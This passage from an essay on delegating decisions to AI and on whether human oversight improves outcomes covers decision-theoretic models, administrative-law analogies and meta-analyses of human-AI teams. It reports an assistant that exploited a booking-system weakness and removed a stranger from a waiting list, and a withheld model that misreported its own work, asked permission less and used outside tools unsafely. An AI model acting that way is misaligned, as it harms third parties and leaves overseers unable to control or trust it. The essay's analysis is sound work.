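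This can make the most accurate machine a poor delegate. One of the paper's examples is an agent that books flights, which users may avoid for business trips because the right choice depends on company rules. Suppose half of all trips are for business, and the right fare for a business trip is always £400. For personal trips, the right fare is £100 in a cheap week and £300 in an expensive one, and the two are equally common. The user knows what kind of trip it is, and the agent knows what kind of week it is.

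Greenwood and colleagues square each error, so large ones count for more. A designer who wants the lowest average squared error over all trips will have the agent pay £250 in cheap weeks and £350 in expensive ones. The agent then averages 12,500 on personal trips. A user who always pays £200 for those trips averages 10,000, so she never uses the agent. If the designer ignores business trips, the agent will pay £100 in cheap weeks and £300 in expensive ones. Its average over all trips doubles from 12,500 to 25,000, but it gets every personal trip right. The user delegates those and books her business trips herself, and neither she nor the agent makes a mistake.

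Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best teammate can outperform the best stand-alone machine by an arbitrarily large margin, though finding the best teammate is computationally hard in general. Their categories also explain why the clinic's unusual letter is hard to handle. The dermatologist might want to keep every letter that mentions an immunosuppressant, but such a letter looks like all the others until she opens it, so she has to either delegate all of them or read them all.

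### Accuracy, alignment and reach

So far, the nurse and the program have differed in their error rates and costs, and "error" has meant the same thing for both. A delegate may also want something different from its principal, or be able to do things the principal can't. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines these differences in one model. A delegate's accuracy is how well its beliefs fit the facts, its alignment is how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach is the range of actions and situations open to it. The principal is unsure about all three and has to decide whether she expects to do better by delegating.

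In one of their examples, accuracy and alignment conflict. Alice can open a box or leave it shut. It contains –5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and leaving it shut gives her 0. By herself she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Her delegate, Bob, first learns one amount that is not in the box. If he wanted exactly what she wants, he would leave the box shut only after ruling out the 8, because the remaining amounts average –1, and Alice's average would rise to 2.33.

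But Bob is biased. Half the time he values opening the box 4 more than Alice does, and half the time 3 less. If she delegates to him, her average across the 12 equally likely cases is 1.92. His information alone would raise her average by 0.33, but his bias lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If he undervalued opening the box by 1 instead of 3, he would still open it after ruling out the 3. Her average would then rise to 2.17, and she should delegate.

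In another example, Alice and Bob agree about everything, but she can open only three boxes, while he can open those and two more. Alice's boxes are worth 0.67 on average if she opens only those worth opening. Bob's extra boxes never contain a loss, and his average is 1.9, so Alice should delegate even if he charges her 1 each time. Greater reach can also make delegation worse. The clinic's program cost £100 more per decision because it could cancel a biopsy, and removing that power solved the problem without changing the program's accuracy or alignment.

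### Why delegating everything is so much harder

Suppose Bob shares Alice's values and faces the same decisions as she would. When should she be willing to let him make any decision at all? Kevin Dorst and colleagues answered this in *Deference Done Better* (2021), in a theorem that Herrmann and colleagues use as their starting point. She should do so if and only if she totally trusts him, which means that

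E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. Here E_π is what Alice expects and E is what Bob expects. Whenever she learns that Bob expects X to be at least t, she must expect the same. For example, if the dermatologist learns that the software puts a patient's risk of cancer at 40 per cent or more, her own estimate must become at least 40 per cent. Because X can be negative, the rule also covers low estimates. If the software puts the risk at 5 per cent or less, so must she.

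She needs this much trust because any gap in it makes it possible to construct a decision that she shouldn't delegate. Suppose that when the software estimates at least 40 per cent, she would put the chance of cancer at only 30 per cent. Given a choice between a certain gain of 0.4 and a gain of 1 if the patient has cancer, the software will take the gamble in those cases. She thinks the gamble is worth only 0.3, so she would have done better to take the certain gain herself.

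A delegate can meet the condition without being certain of anything. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the world is in state a or state b, and the principal thinks each is equally likely. The delegate is 80 per cent confident in a when the state is a, and 90 per cent confident in b when the state is b. One option is worth 1 in a and –1 in b, and the other is worth the reverse, so the principal expects 0 from either. When the state is a, the delegate expects 0.8 – 0.2 = 0.6 from the first option and –0.6 from the second. When the state is b, it expects –0.8 and 0.8. It therefore always picks the option worth 1, and the principal should delegate.

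This delegate always leans the right way and is never more confident than it should be. A real system can lean the right way most of the time and still fail the test. Suppose a program is 99 per cent confident in each of its answers but is right only 90 per cent of the time. If a right decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1, it gains 0.8 on average. If a wrong decision loses 20, the program still goes ahead, because at 99 per cent confidence the expected gain is 0.99 – 0.20 = 0.79. The real average is 0.9 – 2 = –1.1. Whether this program is a good delegate therefore depends on the stakes. Overconfidence is a practical worry, as Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models are prone to it even when they are wrong.

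The condition is even stricter when the delegate's values may also differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal would delegate every decision only if, once she learned the delegate's beliefs and values, it would share all her preferences between possible actions. If they disagreed about even one pair of actions in some circumstances, one could construct a decision whose two options differ only in those circumstances, and the delegate would choose the option she likes less.

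In the earlier clinic example, patient A had the higher risk of cancer and patient B had the worse pain, and B went first only if a point of pain counted for more than one percentage point of risk. If the staff give a point of pain a weight of 1.2 and the software gives it 0.8, the software will put A first when the staff would put B first. Whenever the two weights differ, the software will put some possible pair of patients in the wrong order.

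But the clinic may rarely see such patients. If one patient has both the higher risk and the worse pain, the staff and the software will agree on who goes first, however they weigh risk against pain. So even if the software is unfit to make every decision, the clinic could let it order these pairs and send the others to the dermatologist.

Herrmann and colleagues make the same point with a bet on rain. A principal who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely will be offered a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. Her delegate will say either 60 or 40 per cent, and she believes it is so underconfident that 60 means certain rain and 40 means none. If x is 0.5, the delegate accepts only when it will rain, so she gains 0.25 on average, compared with 0 if she decides alone. If x is 0.9, the delegate refuses even when rain is certain, but she would also refuse if she decided alone. She never does worse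 by delegating than by deciding alone, although she could disagree with the delegate's choice if she heard its forecast.

### What the model leaves out

Human delegates would also fail the theorem's test for delegating every decision, since nobody shares all the preferences of their doctor or financial adviser. This makes the result less damaging to AI. The theorem also counts decisions included only because the proof needs them. A company considering whether to give an AI system broad authority will care how often harmful disagreements arise, so it needs to know the expected gains and losses over the decisions it is likely to face. Herrmann and colleagues offer a way to compare these gains and losses, but so far only for decisions to accept or reject a single gamble.

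Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties have consistent preferences, assign probabilities to everything and always choose what they expect to be best. They admit that AI systems based on neural networks may not meet these assumptions. A language model might rank A above B when the letter about A comes first and reverse the ranking when it comes second. Such a model has no fixed set of values for the principal to learn. They reply that broad delegation would be even harder to justify with an inconsistent delegate, which seems right. But their results about when limited delegation is worthwhile would then need testing on actual systems.

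The principal also needs some idea of how accurate and well aligned the system is. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn whether to delegate by trying both ways and keeping whichever works better, and in their simulations this usually settles on the right choice. They accept that this method suits low-stakes, repeated decisions. The clinic could use trial and error for the length of appointments, but not to find out how often the program cancels urgent biopsies.

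The model also neglects harm to other people unless the principal cares about it, because it measures success by her own values. A delegate that does exactly what a selfish principal wants would therefore have perfect alignment. The model ignores whether the principal has the right to make the decision, too.

### Limits, checks and reasons

Few people could calculate the expected value of delegating to an AI from their beliefs about its values. Tomašev and colleagues offer rules that require less information. The main rule is to delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the delegator should keep dividing the task until someone can check each part. The clinic can't easily check a plan for next month's appointments as a whole, but it can check that every patient has a slot, no room is double-booked and every biopsy has a nurse. Someone who can check the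 result needs to know less about what the delegate believes or wants.

Under this rule, every part of a plan can pass its own check and the whole can still fail, as the clinic's Saturday session showed earlier. The rule also doesn't suit decisions with no agreed right answer. For those, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to supply the values and comment on successive attempts.

Checking costs money too. If a wrong appointment costs the clinic £100, the nurse costs £25 a decision and the program £11, so monitoring that costs more than £14 a decision removes the benefit. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a human delegate may be cheaper for critical tasks because an AI would need so much monitoring. They think short, predictable, low-stakes tasks can go ahead without elaborate precautions.

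Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for rules on delegating to AI. Congress gives power to agencies that know more about their field than Congress or the courts do, but that may drift from their original purpose. Caputo thinks people who delegate to advanced AI face a similar problem, and he thinks administrative law shows they can benefit from an expert delegate without giving it full discretion. He is writing about using AI to govern AI, but several of his lessons would also apply to a hospital that delegates decisions to AI.

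One option is to delegate for a limited purpose. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major significance. A clinic might tell its software to rank patients by expected harm from delay, using weights its staff chose, and keep the power to change those weights for itself. Caputo suggests that people may want to keep some matters largely in human hands, such as the thresholds for critical risks from AI or the rules for autonomous AI in the military.

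Procedure can make up for some of what an overseer doesn't understand. A court may be unable to tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct, but it can check that the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, instead of a justification it made up afterwards. Agencies must also publish proposed rules and let people comment, which makes the rules more legitimate and brings in facts that the experts lack. Similarly, a patient could tell a clinic that its software always gives people from one village appointments before the first bus arrives.

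Caputo would sometimes disagree with Tomašev and colleagues. Suppose nobody will know for five years whether the clinic's ranking was right. Under the checking rule, the clinic should divide the task further or do it itself. Caputo could allow the delegation if the software had a clear principle to follow, gave reasons and left major changes to an accountable person. Caputo's approach is more realistic about expert work, much of which can't be checked right away, but it relies heavily on the reasons being true, which nobody can take for granted with a language model. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually give people more insight into AI than they have into officials. Until those techniques are reliable, the checking rule seems safer where mistakes could do serious harm.

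Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems. The law is also unsettled. For decades, American courts deferred to an agency's interpretation of the statute that created it, until the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that this gave agencies too much autonomy.

### When a capable system exceeds its authority

In August 2026, an Australian man described asking an AI assistant to get him into a full gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant used a weakness in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, notes that the man had not explicitly approved the removal and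 that the assistant could not undo it.

Low intelligence is a poor explanation for what the assistant did, because a less able one would have reported that the class was full. The assistant had the skill to get the result, but it used means that the man hadn't authorised and that the gym would never have allowed. The Indian Express asks how much of the process a user hands over along with the task. The man delegated a goal, and the assistant acted as if he had also authorised every available method.

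Better understanding alone might not have prevented the incident, because a system that can state a rule may still break it while pursuing a goal. Someone could object that a truly intelligent assistant would have understood that people don't get to remove strangers from waiting lists. Perhaps this one didn't understand that, but one incident can't settle whether it did.

ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and have a person approve what they do. The advice about access is the most useful here, because the risk depends on what the agent can reach as well as on what the user asks for. Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, and by the standard of the cost threshold the man had almost nothing at stake, but someone else lost a place. Most of what people ask agents to do also sounds low-risk. The Indian Express describes a study of hundreds of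 millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser, whose early users mostly delegated chores such as editing documents, searching for products and changing account settings.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with a more capable system. In late September 2026, it abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking for permission before going ahead. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

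This is OpenAI's account of its own tests, and the company may have had other reasons for dropping the model. But it had little to gain by inventing these faults. If the account is accurate, OpenAI held back a model that was more capable than its predecessor because it was a less trustworthy delegate.

A more accurate program can be the worse choice if it exceeds its authority more often. Suppose an older program and a newer one each cost £1 a decision to run. The older one makes errors in 10 per cent of cases and exceeds its authority once in 10,000. The newer one makes errors in 5 per cent of cases but exceeds its authority once in 1,000. If each breach of authority costs £10,000, breaches add an average of £1 a decision for the older program and £10 for the newer one. If an ordinary error costs £100, the older program costs £12 a decision in total and the newer one £16. The newer program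 is cheaper only when an ordinary error costs more than £180.

Dishonest reports do further damage because people can't undo a mistake they don't know about. When three-quarters of the clinic's £1,000 errors were discovered in time, the program was worth using at £29 a decision. If it concealed half of the errors that patients and staff would otherwise have discovered in time, its average error would cost £640 and each decision would cost £65, nearly twice as much as the nurse.

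An obedient system also has drawbacks. According to Mint, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A program that asked the nurse to decide every appointment would cost £21 per appointment, more than the nurse alone. If it asked about one appointment in 20, the average cost would be £2, which could still be good value if it asked about the right one.

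People can also limit what a delegate can do without relying on it to obey. The gym's booking system could have blocked any customer from removing another, whether the request came from a person or a program. The assistant would then have had to tell the man he was still on the waiting list.

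## Does keeping a person in charge improve decisions?

Technical limits prevent only the harms that somebody foresaw. For the rest, organisations usually rely on a person who reviews the system's proposals and can overrule them. This helps only if the person can tell good proposals from bad ones, and in experiments people often can't. The person and system together may therefore do worse than the better of the two would alone.

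### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. Many had several conditions, so the experiments gave 370 effect sizes.

Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g to compare tasks scored in different ways. It divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. In the table, a positive g means people and AI did better together than the party in the first column did alone.

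| People and AI together, compared with | g | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | –0.23 | –0.39 to –0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was AI | –0.54 | –0.71 to –0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Human-AI synergy, in which the combination does better than either alone, was typical only where people alone had done better than the AI.

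The experiments support the argument that people should decide because AI is less capable, but only where AI really is less capable, and there they favour giving the person an AI adviser. Where AI decides better than people, adding a person tended to lower its performance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments mostly tested what people mean when they ask for a human in charge.

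One group of researchers used the same interface for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both. With the hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, and people working with the AI 69 per cent, so they overrode the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

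The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from choices among fixed options. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), but the confidence interval includes zero.

The studies also end in June 2023, before most of the AI systems that people now use were released. The average loss has apparently persisted since then, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that the loss was disappearing. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420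 papers, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). But in the 171 cases where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = –0.35, with an interval from –0.52 to –0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to –0.20.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update therefore needs more independent checking than an ordinary review. More than nine in ten of its effect sizes came from studies that didn't test the AI alone. Such studies can show that a tool helps its users, but not whether the tool would have done better without them.

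Trials with doctors have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In two later trials, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI had no clear advantage over AI alone.

### How a reviewer can make a good system worse

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases, each with two options, and a reviewer looks at every decision. She reverses half of the system's errors and a tenth of its correct decisions.

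| System's correct answers | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she reverses | Correct answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 60 | 740 |
| 800 | 100 | 80 | 820 |
| 900 | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| 990 | 5 | 99 | 896 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She is five times as likely to reverse an error as a correct answer, which is respectable. But when the system is right 900 times, she has only 100 errors to correct and 900 correct answers she could wrongly reverse.

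If the system is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer reverses a share h of its errors and a share f of its correct answers, the share of correct decisions after review is

a(1 – f) + (1 – a)h.

Review therefore helps only if the system's accuracy, a, is below h/(h + f). For this reviewer the limit is 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. To improve a system that is right 90 per cent of the time while still catching half of its errors, she would have to reverse fewer than 5.6 per cent of its correct answers. For a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, she would have to reverse fewer than about 0.5 per cent.

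Real reviewers probably change their behaviour as a system improves, and some errors matter more than others. With the 900-case system, the reviewer corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 90. Her review still does more good than harm if the mistakes she corrects are, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. A reviewer who catches missed cancers but adds some unnecessary appointments could easily meet that standard. But the clinic would have to know which mistakes she catches, and it can't learn that just from knowing that a doctor checks every decision.

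### Would people do better if they could learn?

In most of these experiments, nobody told the participants whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this made human-AI collaboration look worse than it has to be. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the correct answer after each case.

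| Studies | Effect sizes | g against the better of the two | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | –0.17 | –0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | –0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | –0.31 | –0.48 to –0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | –0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues estimated the difference between studies with and without feedback at 0.34 (interval –0.01 to 0.69). Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, they estimated it at 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). They interpret this to mean that explanations help people who can find out when the AI was wrong, and that without feedback people cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one.

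The estimates give stronger support to the finding about explanations without feedback, whose interval lies wholly below zero, than to the finding about feedback, where both intervals include zero. The evidence is also correlational. None of the 74 studies compared people with and without feedback on the same task, so the studies with feedback may have done better for some other reason. Berger and colleagues found effects in the same direction when they controlled for other features of the studies one at a time, but they agree that only experiments can show whether feedback was the cause.

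Two more recent experiments come closer to doing so. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students talked to an assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. In the first experiment, they received feedback after each conversation and came to rely on the assistant according to how helpful it had been. The second experiment, with 144 students, was the same except that it gave no feedback. These students showed no systematic change in how often they followed the assistant, so working with a bad assistant repeatedly did not teach them that it was bad. The experiments measured reliance, so they don't show that feedback would produce synergy, but they support the mechanism that Berger's group proposed.

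Feedback is hard to arrange outside a laboratory. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gave its participants no feedback, because in professional work it is often absent or long delayed. If another hospital tells the skin clinic that a patient near the bottom of its list had melanoma, the news may arrive months later. The dermatologist probably never read that patient's letter, and would hardly remember it by then if she had.

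### Keeping the two judgements separate

A clinic can also change the order in which people and AI decide. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

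The researchers worked out what this procedure would have decided in ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the likelihood of rearrest. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

The difference comes from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. In every 1,000 cases, there were about 210 in which the AI was right and the person's first judgement was wrong, and about 130 in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. People who received advice tended to keep their own answer. They switched to the AI's correct answer only 34 per cent of the time and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, so they got about 175 of the 340 right. Tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer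 in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they got about 210 of the 340 right. They rejected fewer of the AI's mistakes but accepted more of its correct answers, which outnumbered its mistakes in these cases.

Some algebra shows how much separate judgements can achieve. Let p be the accuracy of each person and q that of the AI, and suppose that their errors are independent. The final decision is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees, which happens with probability

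pq + p²(1 – q) + (1 – p)qp.

If people are right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, the result is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or 92.8 per cent. In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 90 to 86 per cent when the reviewer saw the system's answers first. Here people who are less accurate than the AI improve the result, and would do so as long as they were right more than 75 per cent of the time. So an AI's greater capability isn't enough to show that people should leave the decision to it, because a less capable person can still improve the outcome if she makes different mistakes and the procedure uses her judgement well.

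In practice the errors are not independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Tie-breakers were right 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 47 per cent when it was wrong. If the errors were independent, the two rates would have been equal. The procedure also fails when people know very little about the task. It did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations on a set of hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51 per cent of the time, close to chance.

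It also takes a lot of work, because a person has to judge every case and a second person had to break ties in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The skin clinic would need someone to read all 120 letters and someone else to reread 26 to 59 of them, but the dermatologist has time for six. A more realistic plan would cover only the 20 letters nearest the cut-off for an early appointment. A nurse could judge those 20 without seeing the software's ranking, leaving the dermatologist perhaps four to ten ties to break. Berger and colleagues also recommend saving the most skilled people for breaking ties.

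Another way to save people's time is to send them only the cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with 1,886 questions on subjects from science to detecting deception. After setting aside one group of questions that were too easy for the AI, they used the AI's answer when it was confident and a human answer when it was not. The AI alone got 68.9 per cent right, and the best combination got 69.3 per cent.

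People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even perfect sorting of questions between them would have raised the score to only about 78 per cent. Actual sorting achieved a small fraction of that gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for the AI alone. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. They improved by 5.3 points on the questions it had got wrong, which was not statistically significant.

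The participants were members of the public, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model; better ones have since been released. Specialists might have caught more errors, and a better model would have made fewer. The clinic's plan to have software pass unusual letters to a person has the same weakness as Xu's experiment, because it depends on the software identifying which letters it is likely to get wrong.

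### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. It takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning; for example, a nurse may not question a dangerous dose because no alert appeared. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

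Laziness only partly explains why people fail to correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. As the dermatologist's case showed earlier, someone with no time to check does best to approve the AI's suggestion.

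People may reject correct AI advice as often as they follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessed tissue samples with and without AI advice. About 7 per cent of the time, wrong advice led them into an error they would probably not have made alone. They were also reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

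These findings look contradictory, since people appear to trust AI both too much and too little. The difference may depend partly on whether people form an opinion before they see the AI's advice. The pathologists had, as had the people in the ten datasets who kept their own answers. Someone who sees the AI's answer first has no opinion to defend and may start from that answer.

Automation bias lowers h, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, and distrust raises f, the share of its correct answers that she makes wrong. A reviewer who approved everything would leave the system at 900 correct cases, which is better than the 860 that the conscientious reviewer achieved. But the clinic would then be paying her only to sign off, and patients told that a doctor had checked their case would be misled.

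### Oversight that exists on paper

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) studied 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green first objects that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most of the evidence suggests otherwise.

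An organization can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having a person approve everything. Letting people override the algorithm often makes decisions worse, as it did for the bail judges whose overrides were mostly less accurate than the algorithm. Green adds that London police using live facial recognition overestimated how often its matches were correct by a factor of three. Requiring officials to understand the algorithm doesn't reliably help, since explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

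Green also finds the policies incoherent. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score in sentencing because they remained free to disregard it. It upheld one man's sentence on the ground that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

His second objection is that ineffective oversight is worse than none. It reassures the public about a bad algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the official who was supposed to catch it. He thinks an agency that trusts an algorithm only if people often overrule it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He would require agencies to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to obtain public approval.

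Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase comes from engineering systems in which a person received information from a remote machine and sent instructions back, forming a loop. Most decision systems have no such loop, and a patient or a defendant may learn from the phrase only that a person was present. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is of it.

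Green's first objection is too general. He himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors, and later experiments show clear gains where people are better than the AI. But this doesn't weaken his demand for evidence. If oversight works in some places and does harm in others, an agency can't assume that its own arrangement helps.

### Approving the work of an agent

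Most of this research concerns systems that give one answer at a time, but an AI agent may read files, write messages and change records for an hour, asking for approval as it goes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers ask users to oversee agents but have designed the agents in ways that undermine that oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise the problem of supervising an AI agent as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has her own work to do while she checks the agent's, and it produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than she can read them. It asks for permission so often that she stops paying attention, which developers call approval fatigue. She also loses track of the details she would need to spot a mistake, and perhaps loses some of the skill.

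Suppose an agent asks permission for 200 actions a day, two of which would do real harm, and the user can examine only 20 properly. If she picks those 20 at random, she will examine a harmful one about once every five days. If the agent instead has standing permission for 180 routine actions and asks only about the other 20, she can examine them all. She then has more control even though she gives fewer approvals, provided the harmful actions are among the 20.

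Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could spread. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training will favour agents that write short, confident summaries, which are easier to approve without thought. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

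Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some change the software, for example by having users record their own view before they see the agent's, or by grouping related actions so users can judge them together. Others change the job, through breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving. They also suggest that employers measure attention, for instance by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

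One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and some of the evidence the paper cites for mental decline is self-reported. Its argument about workload is stronger, because people can't adapt enough to read 200 requests in the time it takes to read 20.

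### When oversight works

How much a reviewer must achieve depends on the purpose of the oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if she prevents disasters.

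The clinic's appointment program, which once in 1,000 decisions cancelled an urgent biopsy at a cost of £100,000, is a good candidate for human review. Suppose the program proposes ten cancellations in every 1,000 decisions, and a nurse checks only those, at £20 each. If she stops nine in ten of the harmful ones, the average cost of these errors falls from £100 a decision to £10, and her time adds 20 pence a decision. The check works because a cancellation is easy to recognise and the nurse can look up whether the biopsy was urgent. Having her also check the length of all 1,000 appointments would cost far more and might make the lengths worse.

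To intervene well, an overseer must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to stop it. According to Gaube and colleagues, both depend on the organisation and the technology as well as the person. The dermatologist has the knowledge and authority but not the time, while a nurse who spots a misplaced patient may lack the authority to act. Neither can notice what the software leaves out of a letter's summary unless the screen also shows the full letter.

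The overseer also has to contribute something the system lacks. She may be better at the task, as people were with the birds. She may know something that isn't in the data, such as that a patient cannot travel alone. Or she may be no better but make different mistakes, in which case she should record her judgement before seeing the system's. If none of these is true, reviewing individual decisions is unlikely to make them more accurate, and her time would do more good elsewhere.

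One such place is what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many decisions and then change the system. The dermatologist could not tell from any single letter that the software ranks older patients too low, but might see it in a table of six months' diagnoses. This review can also use feedback that arrives too late to help the patient it concerns.

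Finally, the clinic has to test whether its oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose the software marks each letter urgent or routine. Over several months, the clinic mixes in 40 test letters with the wrong mark and 40 with the right one. The dermatologist corrects 24 of the wrong marks and changes 2 of the right ones, so h is 0.6 and f is 0.05. Her review then makes the marks more accurate if the software is right less than about 92 per cent of the time, and less accurate if it is right more often. Forty letters of each kind give only a rough answer, since the limit would drop to 86 per cent if she had changed 4 of the right marks. The clinic should also space the test letters out, because a reviewer who keeps finding errors will look harder than she does in an ordinary week.

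## How does deciding with AI change a person's own agency?

Planted errors can show how well the dermatologist checks the software now, but after five years of working with it she may check better or worse, because using AI can change the user. It can narrow her options before she chooses, leave her out of practice, weaken her feeling that she is the one acting, or make it easier to ask the AI for something she would be ashamed to do herself. Researchers have studied all of these effects, but usually only over minutes or months. An effect that disappears when she stops using the AI is much less serious than a lasting loss of agency.

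### Options the user never sees

Suppose an assistant searches 200 listings for a woman who is looking for a flat and shows her five, and she picks one. Narrowing 200 flats to five takes 5.3 halvings (log₂ 40), and narrowing five to one takes another 2.3 (log₂ 5). By this measure, the assistant did about 70 per cent of the choosing.

This may be no loss. If the assistant left out only flats that she couldn't afford or that were too far from her work, the result still follows from her reasons. If it left out flats whose agents hadn't paid for a listing, someone else's reasons mostly determined the result. She would have to look at the other 195 flats to find out which happened.

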